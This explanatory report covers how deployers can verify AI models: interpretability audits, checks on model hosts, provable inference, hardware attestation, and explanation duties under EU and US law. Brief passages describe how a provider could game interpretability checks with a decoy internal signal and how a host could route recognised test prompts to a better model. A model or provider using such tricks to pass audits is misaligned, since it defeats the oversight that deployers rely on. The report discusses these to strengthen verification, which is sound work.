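Some researchers think the methods are too immature for governance to rely on. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this is why they propose a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement. If verifiers cannot reproduce internal evidence reliably, they want governments to demand narrower claims from developers rather than accept weaker evidence for the original claims.

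Lexsi Labs takes most seriously the worry that the pilot would make unreliable evidence look rigorous. A verifier could reproduce a probe's score exactly even if the probe had nothing to do with why the model refuses. Lexsi Labs answers that no single line of evidence is decisive, and that agreement between three lines is harder to explain away. But the lines are less independent than this suggests, because the comparison before and after training tracks the same probe direction or components as the other two, and the provider writes the code for all three.

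A provider might also train its model to pass, for example by giving it an internal signal for "dangerous request" that the probe detects but that plays no part in refusals. Patching should expose this, because disabling an idle signal would not change how often the model refuses. It is unknown whether a determined provider could satisfy all three lines at once, and Seth and Sankarapu say that any future standard should treat resistance to gaming as a basic requirement. They also acknowledge that publishing which components produce refusals could help an attacker disable them.

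Others would rather limit the damage a model can do, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu reply that laws often require answers about the model itself, which such controls don't provide. A deployer may care more about the damage, which a hard limit in the refund tool restricts regardless of the model's objectives.

### Standards for reviewing interpretability research

A verifier that reruns the provider's code can confirm that it produces the reported numbers, but the provider may still have chosen the wrong analysis. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) calls for shared standards that would help reviewers judge such choices. Six of its seven authors list an affiliation with Martian, an AI company.

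The Lexsi Labs proposal begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. A business that had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

Patching shows how easily this can happen. The method often replaces activations from one prompt with activations from an altered version of it, and the result can depend on how the researcher altered the prompt. Measuring the effect in probabilities instead of the model's raw scores can also change which components appear most important. Lan and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several sets of prompts. They also suggest following up probes with interventions, reporting failures as well as successes, and running each method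 on a randomised model to check that it no longer finds anything, as in the earlier tests of heatmaps.

They propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and where guidelines develop from what works. The platform would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and that nobody should rely on the guidelines until researchers have tested them in practice.

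The Lexsi verifier would therefore have no accepted standard to apply today. It could still adopt some of these suggestions by reserving part of the computing budget for variations that the provider did not choose. Otherwise, it might reproduce a result that depends on one convenient set of prompts.

### What the verdict would tell a deployer

Suppose the provider of the kettle firm's model obtains a certificate stating that a verifier reproduced the provider's evidence about the model refusing to help with biological weapons. The firm would learn that someone other than the provider had examined the model's internals and got the same numbers, but it would learn nothing about how the model handles refunds. It would also need separate proof that its host serves the weights the verifier examined.

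A more relevant claim would be "the model reliably refuses refunds that contradict the order record". Because the verifier controls the test prompts, a group of retailers could pay for one audit and supply messages from their own customers. But Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider behavioural tests adequate for this claim, and the firm can run those without the provider's help. The firm could also investigate surprising decisions for roughly $1 to $2 per case by editing the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

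Internal evidence could add a reason to expect the agent to resist untested tricks. If the same components produced refusals across many kinds of fraud, and disabling them made the agent give in to all of those frauds, the firm could be somewhat more confident that the agent would resist a new kind. The pilot's thresholds do not require a provider to show this, so the firm would have to ask for it as part of the claim.

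A published failure might be more useful to the firm than a success. If a verifier couldn't reproduce the provider's numbers with the provider's own code, the firm would have good reason to discount the fraud detector's accuracy figure too and leave the refund limit at £100.

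## Proving that the model served is the model examined

A certificate about one set of weights helps the kettle firm only if its host runs those weights. The host might update the model, compress it to save money, or send some requests to a cheaper one, and the replies could still read well.

Hosts of open models are the easiest to check, because the published weights provide a standard to compare them with.

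### How Moonshot checks other hosts

Many other companies host Moonshot AI's open Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why Moonshot began testing those hosts. After it released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores. Many of these came from wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. But Moonshot also saw a large gap between its own service and an outside one on a benchmark. It then tested more hosts and called such differences "widespread".

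Moonshot AI's earlier tool concentrated on tool calls, such as looking up an order. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the procedure is to send a host the same prompts that Moonshot has run on its own service, then compare when the model calls a tool and what it sends to the tool. In November 2025, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on Fireworks, an outside host. All the calls had the right format, but the Fireworks version made 13 per cent fewer than the standard service. A refund agent with that fault might decide more cases without looking up the order.

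The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, has six tests. One checks that the host enforces the right decoding settings. The others cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. Running all six in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

The mathematics test is there partly to catch damage from compression, which shows up more in long answers. If compression changes one token in 10,000, it has a 1 per cent chance of altering a 100-token reply and a 95 per cent chance of altering a 30,000-token one. Many altered replies will still be correct, but the problem would barely show in a test with short answers.

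An honest host can serve the right weights and still get the wrong behaviour from the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The fix included an updated chat template, which arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text given to the model.

Conversely, a host could pass with altered weights if the alterations didn't affect the tests, or if it recognised the public prompts and sent them to a better copy. The verifier also uses Moonshot's own service as the standard, so it doesn't check Moonshot.

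### What lower precision does to a probe

Hosts often compress a model by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, and four bits only 16. Suppose the first activation in the fraud example came from weights of 0.93, −0.37 and 0.51, multiplied by inputs of 2, 1 and 1:

1.86 − 0.37 + 0.51 = 2.0.

If the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.2, the weights become 1.0, −0.4 and 0.6, and the activation becomes 2.2. If rounding also changes the other two activations from −1.0 and 0.5 to −1.1 and 0.4, the probe's score rises from 0.77 to 0.81. A firm that stops refunds at 0.8 would now stop this one, although the message and the probe have not changed.

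A real probe adds up thousands of activations, so many rounding errors cancel out, but a consistent shift does more harm. Suppose the scores of honest customers' messages, before the sigmoid, follow a bell curve, and the firm has set its threshold to flag one in a thousand of these messages. If compression raises every score, for honest and fraudulent messages alike, by 0.3 standard deviations, the probe flags 2.6 in a thousand honest messages, but its AUROC does not change.

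Whether a given probe still works after compression therefore has to be measured. Whoever runs the model can put the same labelled messages through the original and compressed versions, compare the probe's error rates at the chosen threshold, and retrain it if they differ. Moonshot's six tests cover only outputs, so a host could pass them all even if compression had made a monitor such as Goodfire's less accurate.

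### Proving which weights produced a reply

Cryptography offers a stricter check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it.

The provider first computes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. It cannot later substitute other weights under the same fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) describes how the provider then records the model's computation for each request and produces a proof that this computation used the committed weights, followed the agreed rules and led to the reply. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

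Such checks are practical because checking a computation can be far cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a provider multiplies two matrices (semicolons separate the rows), A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 3], and reports the product as C = [4 6; 10 13]. A checker picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes

A(Br) = A(2, 7) = (16, 34), but Cr = (16, 36).

The results differ, so C is wrong (its last entry should be 12). For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. The check can miss an error for some values of r, so the provider must not know r before it commits to C.

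FlashProve uses a more elaborate method, called a zkSNARK, that also depends on random checks. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the weights, whereas the checker above had to see A and B. *Sable* (2026), which presents a proof system without this protection, estimates that its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 requests, the number the kettle firm sends in 12 days.

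The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and 孙 give these figures for one H100 processor and requests of 1,024 tokens.

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Provider, once per model | About 39 minutes |
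| Prove one request by itself | Provider | About 58 seconds |
| Prove 24 requests together | Provider | About 223 seconds, or 9 seconds each |
| Check one proof | Customer, on an ordinary processor | About 17 seconds |

FlashProve is a large advance. It takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as a standard program needs to read in the same requests. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model.

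The firm could pay for proofs of a random sample of replies instead of all of them. At 9.3 seconds per proof, one H100 would take about 129 hours to prove a month's 50,000 replies, but 46 minutes to prove 300. If the host had used another model for 1 per cent of replies, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The host would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the firm had picked. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for a successor, includes sampling of this kind.

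### What FlashProve leaves open

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which a returns policy and an order history could easily exceed. In the main test, each proof covered only the first token after the prompt, although checking every token of a reply did not take measurably longer.

The proof also covers only a particular form of the model. *FlashProve-Next* points out that FlashProve works on an integer version of 4-bit weights, and only when the model always picks the most likely token or uses a fixed random seed. If a provider serves the model with different arithmetic, the proof applies to a slightly different model, whose activations may differ enough to change a probe's results. FlashProve's successor is meant to handle the provider's own arithmetic within a certified tolerance, and to hide the model's architecture, which FlashProve does not hide.

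Customers get the reply before the proof, so a tampered reply can do harm before anyone checks it. The kettle firm could avoid most of this harm by holding a £500 refund until the proof had passed, which would take about four minutes at the speeds in the table.

Using the system still requires some trust in its software. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. It published the code so that others can inspect it. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory has plans to deploy the system.

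Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that outside evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that they are testing the model being served. Even with a finished product, researchers reporting findings about internals would have to publish the fingerprint of the weights they examined. A firm with only the provider's fingerprint could tell whether the model has changed since last month, but not whether it is the model described in the system card.

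### Attestation by trusted hardware

Lexsi Labs wants verifiers to examine models inside sealed hardware, and the same hardware can also serve models. The processor measures the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer controls. The customer's software compares that signed measurement with the expected one.

The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) does this with a tool called Modelwrap. The tool divides the model's files into blocks, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each block, and then hashes the hashes until one remains. Changing any block would change that last hash, which Tinfoil publishes. Anyone can download the same version of an open model, run Modelwrap and compare the result with the published hash. With a closed model, someone who has seen the weights must vouch for the hash, as with FlashProve.

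Attestation applies to the model as the host runs it, with its own arithmetic and long prompts, and needs no compute-intensive proof, but the firm has to trust the chip's maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting in May, adds that current systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and usually cannot handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Kimi K3 takes up about 3 terabytes, so it would be hard to attest.

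An attacker with a laboratory and physical access to the server is unlikely to target a firm that sells kettles. For such a firm, hardware attestation would be good evidence that a careless or cost-cutting host has not swapped the model, as long as the model fits on the attested hardware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* also treats hardware attestation as the option for those who must decide now.

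The workshop also discussed a third method, in which someone else reruns the same request and compares the outputs. The comparison is awkward because processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. For a closed model, the method also requires another party that holds the weights.

### Proving that an explanation follows the agreed method

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of proof from a model's replies to explanations of its decisions. In the paper's example, a bank has to explain why it refused a loan but keeps its model secret, so it could make its explanations look harmless. ExpProof is designed to show the applicant that the explanation came from the same model as the decision and was produced by a method fixed in advance.

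1. **Commitment.** The bank publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. It also fixes the settings of the explanation method, either publicly or with another commitment. The model's architecture is public.

2. **Computation.** The bank runs the model on the applicant's details, x, and returns a decision with a LIME explanation. To make one, LIME creates many altered versions of the application, z₁, z₂ and so on, and records the model's decision f(zᵢ) on each. It then looks for coefficients w that minimise

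   Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁, where πᵢ = exp(−‖x − zᵢ‖² / σ²).

The factor πᵢ gives more weight to versions close to the real application, σ sets how fast that weight falls with distance, and the last term keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The largest coefficients are the explanation. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number used to choose the altered versions, so neither controls which are chosen.

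3. **Proof.** The bank proves in zero knowledge that it used the committed model throughout and that the coefficients are the right ones. Repeating the minimisation inside the proof would be slow, so the bank proves a lower limit on the error instead. If its coefficients give an error of 5.02 and no coefficients could give less than 5.00, they are within 0.02 of the best.

4. **Checking.** The applicant's software verifies the proof without seeing the weights.

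For neural networks with standard LIME, the slowest proof took 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and the largest proof was 13 kilobytes. These were plain fully connected networks, far simpler than language models. LIME needs the model's output on every altered version of an input, so the proving time grows quickly. At FlashProve's speed, an H100 would take about 31 minutes to prove the outputs for 200 altered versions of one customer's message.

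### A correct computation can give a poor explanation

Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, and an applicant earns £8,000. LIME tries incomes between £6,000 and £10,000, along with small changes to the other details. The model refuses every version, so with refusals coded as 0, the best coefficients are all zero. The explanation therefore gives income no importance, even though income alone decided the case. The proof is still valid, because the bank did what it promised.

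Yadav and colleagues call such explanations "vacuous". Their remedy, BorderLIME, searches outward from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it did. Income would reappear in the explanation, but the explanation would describe an imaginary applicant who earns about £20,000, and the real applicant would have to be told this.

LIME can also go wrong near a boundary, because it approximates the model with a simple sum, and the model may not be additive. For example, a refund model might flag an order as fraud if it is marked as a gift or goes to a different address, but not if both are true. Suppose each "yes" is coded as 1 and each "no" as −1, and the output is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. If LIME tries all four combinations and weights them equally, the two flagged cases cancel out and both coefficients are zero, even though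 the two facts together completely determine the decision.

A provider should in principle be able to prove a probe's score, since a linear probe adds only a few simple operations to a computation that FlashProve can already cover. The firm could then be sure that the fraud probe had given 0.77 on the committed model's activations for this message, but it still would not know whether the probe was responding to fraud or to an angry tone.

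### What a contract can secure meanwhile

If the firm's host offers neither proofs nor attestation, the firm can ask for contract terms that make changes to the model detectable. Moonshot's experience suggests that the contract should fix the numerical precision, the decoding settings, the chat template and any instructions that the host adds, as well as the version name. For an open model, the contract can also specify the hash of the weight files and a minimum score on the vendor verifier. If the host and the provider are different companies, the host has to make these promises, because it controls the servers.

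The firm also needs notice of changes and enough time with both versions to repeat the tests it used to set the refund limit, such as the 280 invented tricks and 3,000 honest conversations for a fraud monitor. An urgent security fix may not be able to wait for those tests, so the contract could allow one with same-day notice. The firm could then return to its £100 limit until it had finished testing.

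A company that sells a detector with the model should state the version and precision at which it measured the detector's error rates. When it changes either, it should measure the rates again beforehand or tell customers that the old figures no longer hold.

These promises are hard to enforce if the firm cannot notice a breach, so it should also test between announced changes. In the Meta study of open stand-ins for closed models, one hosted Gemini model's results drifted within about two months. Suppose the firm tries 300 test tricks each month and the agent normally falls for 15. By chance alone, it would fall for 24 or more in fewer than one month in 50. If its true failure rate doubled to 10 per cent, a test using that threshold would detect the change about nine times in ten, but it would usually miss a rise from 5 to 6 per cent.

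The firm should replace some of the test messages each month so that the host cannot learn to recognise them. It should also count how many of the tricks set off the fraud detector, because compression can change the model's activations without changing the agent's replies.

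## A customer refused on a bought-in credit score: the Dun and Bradstreet Austria judgment

So far the kettle firm has needed evidence for its own decisions. It may also need to explain a decision to someone else, such as the woman who thinks the agent took her for a fraudster. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company must explain.

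### A refusal over €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit-scoring company, that she was not creditworthy enough. D&B corresponds to a provider and the operator to a deployer.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to supply this information. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

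D&B lost the case in 2019. It had given CK a score and said that certain facts about her had received "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had arrived at the score. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new.

CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed the personal data D&B had used, the formula, the value D&B had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

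CK had good reason to want a check, because D&B's explanation seemed to describe a different calculation from the one used to refuse her. The information D&B sent her suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how detailed an explanation must be, and whether it must let the person check that the decision was based on it. It also asked what should happen if checking would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could keep a law that generally denied access in such cases.

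### What the Court decided

The Court held that CK could require D&B to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes this close to a legal demand for faithfulness, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result that D&B had sent CK, D&B also had to explain the difference.

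The Court held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. It also held that simply handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A provider could therefore not meet this duty by sending a customer a model's weights, or a list of the thousands of feature values that a sparse autoencoder had computed from her message.

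The Court did not adopt the expert's list or require D&B to give CK the means to verify the explanation. She has a separate right to see the personal data D&B used and check its accuracy.

A company that claims the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general exclusion, because a member state may not decide the outcome in advance.

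The judgment gives someone other than the seller a legal way to examine how the seller's score is calculated. An expert could recalculate a credit score from its formula and compare the result with the explanation. This is much less useful for a language model, because the deployer cannot hand over weights it does not hold, and a regulator who got them from the provider would still have to work out what they show about one customer's case.

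D&B owed CK an explanation even though it was the phone company that had refused her. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains the 2023 ruling behind this, which concerned the German scoring company SCHUFA. Under that ruling, calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. Scoring companies therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by leaving the refusal to their clients.

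### An explanation worked out from queries

The Court suggested that, for credit profiles like CK's, a national court might accept a simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Anyone who can submit data to the scorer can work this out without access to its internals.

Suppose a phone operator accepts customers who score at least 50. The scoring company uses this formula, which the operator cannot see:

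score = 52 − 6 × (unpaid bills) + 0.2 × (months at current address).

A woman with two unpaid bills has lived at her address for five months. She scores 52 − 12 + 1 = 41, so the operator refuses her. To find out why, the operator resubmits her data with some details changed.

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | Refused |
| Male instead of female | 41.0 | Refused |
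| 24 months at her address | 44.8 | Refused |
| One unpaid bill | 47.0 | Refused |
| One unpaid bill and 24 months at her address | 50.8 | Accepted |
| No unpaid bills | 53.0 | Accepted |

The operator can then look for the exact number of months she needs at her address if she has one unpaid bill. She fails at 5 months and passes at 24, so the operator halves the gap each time, trying 14 months (refused), 19 (refused), 21 (accepted) and 20 (accepted). After ten queries, it can write to her: "We would have accepted you with no unpaid bills, or with one unpaid bill and at least 20 months at your address." The method works even if the scorer returns only "accepted" or "refused".

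This resembles attribution by deletion, except that the operator changes a value rather than removing it. Queries can also test a scoring company's account of its method. If several factors had equal weight, varying any one of them across its full range would change the score by the same amount. A good score from resubmitting CK's data would have shown that the refusal was based on other data or a different calculation.

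The operator can run these queries only if it controls the inputs. If a scorer looks up unpaid bills in the scoring company's own files, a client may not be able to change that data, and the scoring company then has to run the queries. Someone also has to keep the version of the scorer used for the decision, since a later version might give different results.

The results apply to one person. The table shows that her sex made no difference to her score, but a more complicated scorer might use sex only for people with no unpaid bills. Someone would have to repeat the test across many different customers to rule that out.

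A language model adds two difficulties. A customer's message has no fixed list of fields to change, and the model's answer may vary between runs. If the refund agent refuses the same message in 60 of 100 runs, a refusal depends partly on chance, and an honest explanation to the customer would have to include that.

The GDPR right may not cover a refused refund, because it applies only if the refusal significantly affects the customer and no person made the decision. But CK's dispute was over €10 a month, which suggests that a small sum does not necessarily put the firm outside the law.

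### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not refunds. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of these duties but left the wording of the provisions below unchanged. The dates given here apply to uses on the list.

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
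|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system gives deployers instructions and makes the system clear enough for them to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, appoints competent overseers, monitors the system, keeps its logs and tells people when it uses the system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
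| Article 53 and Annex XII | The provider of a general-purpose model gives documentation to businesses that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A credit scorer already on the market in December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A phone operator could therefore keep using an old scorer for years without getting the information that Article 13 requires.

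Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output. The deployer must give this explanation, although it may know little about how the system works.

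According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much a refused customer can demand under it before then.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring interpretability. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation methods to the article's requirements that providers give deployers information to help them explain and interpret a system's output. The Act qualifies these requirements with "where applicable", so a provider whose system produces no explanations may have little to hand over. As Seth and Sankarapu pointed out, Article 14 sets no standard of faithfulness.

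The kettle firm benefits mainly from Article 53. The Act treats a business that builds an AI system on someone else's model as the provider of that system, so the firm is entitled to the documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. This covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. The list includes no attributions, probes or other findings about activations, and Article 53 lets the model's provider protect its trade secrets.

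The July 2026 amendments gave some other businesses a stronger claim to access. When a company builds a high-risk system on a model bought from a supplier, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and "technical access" that the builder needs to comply with the Act. The supplier can be fined for breaking this rule, which also applies from December 2027. A lender that builds a credit scorer on a language model could argue that it needs probe readings or activations to comply, but the Act does not say that such a lender needs them.

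A related rule applies when a company turns another provider's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell the company about known failures and give it targeted access for testing, unless the provider has clearly stated that its system may not be changed into a high-risk one.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. In one of the regulation's examples, which Venable (2023) quotes, a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

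The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had published two circulars applying this duty to AI. One, from 2022, said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The other, from 2023, said that lenders must not pick a reason from the CFPB's sample form that does not accurately describe why they refused.

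The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, it described such guidance as generally non-binding and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. Regulation B still applies, and NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains how lawyers can continue to use the withdrawn documents in court. But the CFPB also said it was reducing enforcement, so a lender that gives vague reasons now faces less risk from that regulator.

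Even a lender that knows its scoring formula has to decide which reasons were the main ones, and the answer can depend on whom it compares the applicant with. If a US lender used the formula above, it could compare the woman with an applicant who has no unpaid bills and 24 months at one address. She would then lose 12 points for her bills and 3.8 for her short stay. If it instead compared her with an average accepted applicant, who might have one unpaid bill and 60 months at one address, she would lose 6 points for her bills and 11 for her short stay.

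The main reason changes with the comparison used, although the formula and the applicant stay the same. Regulation B's official commentary does not prescribe one comparison, and better interpretability would not determine which to use. A lender should therefore choose its comparison in advance and use it for every applicant.

### What US supervisors expect of banks that buy models

Banks had followed the same US guidance on managing model risk since 2011. In April 2026, three federal supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC also issued to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the change also removed 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

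Under the new guidance, a bank should have a vendor's model validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, even if the vendor does not give it the code, data or methods. The bank should also understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

A bank can make that comparison without access to the model's internals. Suppose it accepts 5,000 customers and the bought-in model predicts that 4 per cent, or 200, will default. If customers default independently, the actual number would typically differ from 200 by about 14 through chance alone. If 260 default, then the model is almost certainly underestimating the risk.

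The supervisors also mention "interpretability measures" as one way to judge whether a model's design is sound when its theory is hard to evaluate. This is unusually direct support for interpretability from a regulator. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to set their own controls for them. Its support for interpretability therefore covers conventional credit models but not the language models that most of the research in earlier sections examined.

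The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank would have to get the vendor's cooperation through its contract.

### Which methods can meet which duties

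| Duty | What could meet it today |
|---|---|
| Tell someone how different data would have changed a credit score | Queries to the scorer |
| Give specific reasons for refusing credit | Queries or the formula, once the lender has chosen a comparison |
| Explain an AI system's role in a decision | Records of how the business decided, with queries to identify the main elements |
| Monitor a bought-in model | Records of its predictions and their outcomes |
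| Document a general-purpose model for businesses that build on it | Paperwork from the provider |
| Show that a bought-in model's design is sound | Tests of its outputs, with interpretability as further evidence if the vendor gives access |
| Help overseers interpret a system's output correctly | Possibly interpretability, if tests on the overseers show that it helps |
| Describe how a language model actually reached one decision | No current method, if the description must cover its internal computation |

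Interpretability could help most in checking a model's design. If a credit model used an applicant's postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, altering its internal representation of ethnicity might reveal this, while queries that changed one field at a time might not. The vendor would have to run the test or let someone else run it. Interpretability's value for human oversight is less certain, given the results of the Michigan experiment with heatmaps.

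The last row matters for any business that lets a language model make decisions about people. By querying the model, the business can show that a customer would have got her refund if she had written something different, and a court might accept that as an explanation. But queries don't reveal the procedure the model followed. A probe reading or a written account of the model's activations might suggest one, though not reliably enough for the business to present it as fact.

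The firm can avoid much of this problem by giving the language model a smaller role. The agent could extract the order number and the stated fault from the message, while ordinary software applied the returns policy. If the software refused a refund because the return period had run out, the firm could give the customer that reason knowing it was the real one. She could then dispute the delivery date if the firm had it wrong.
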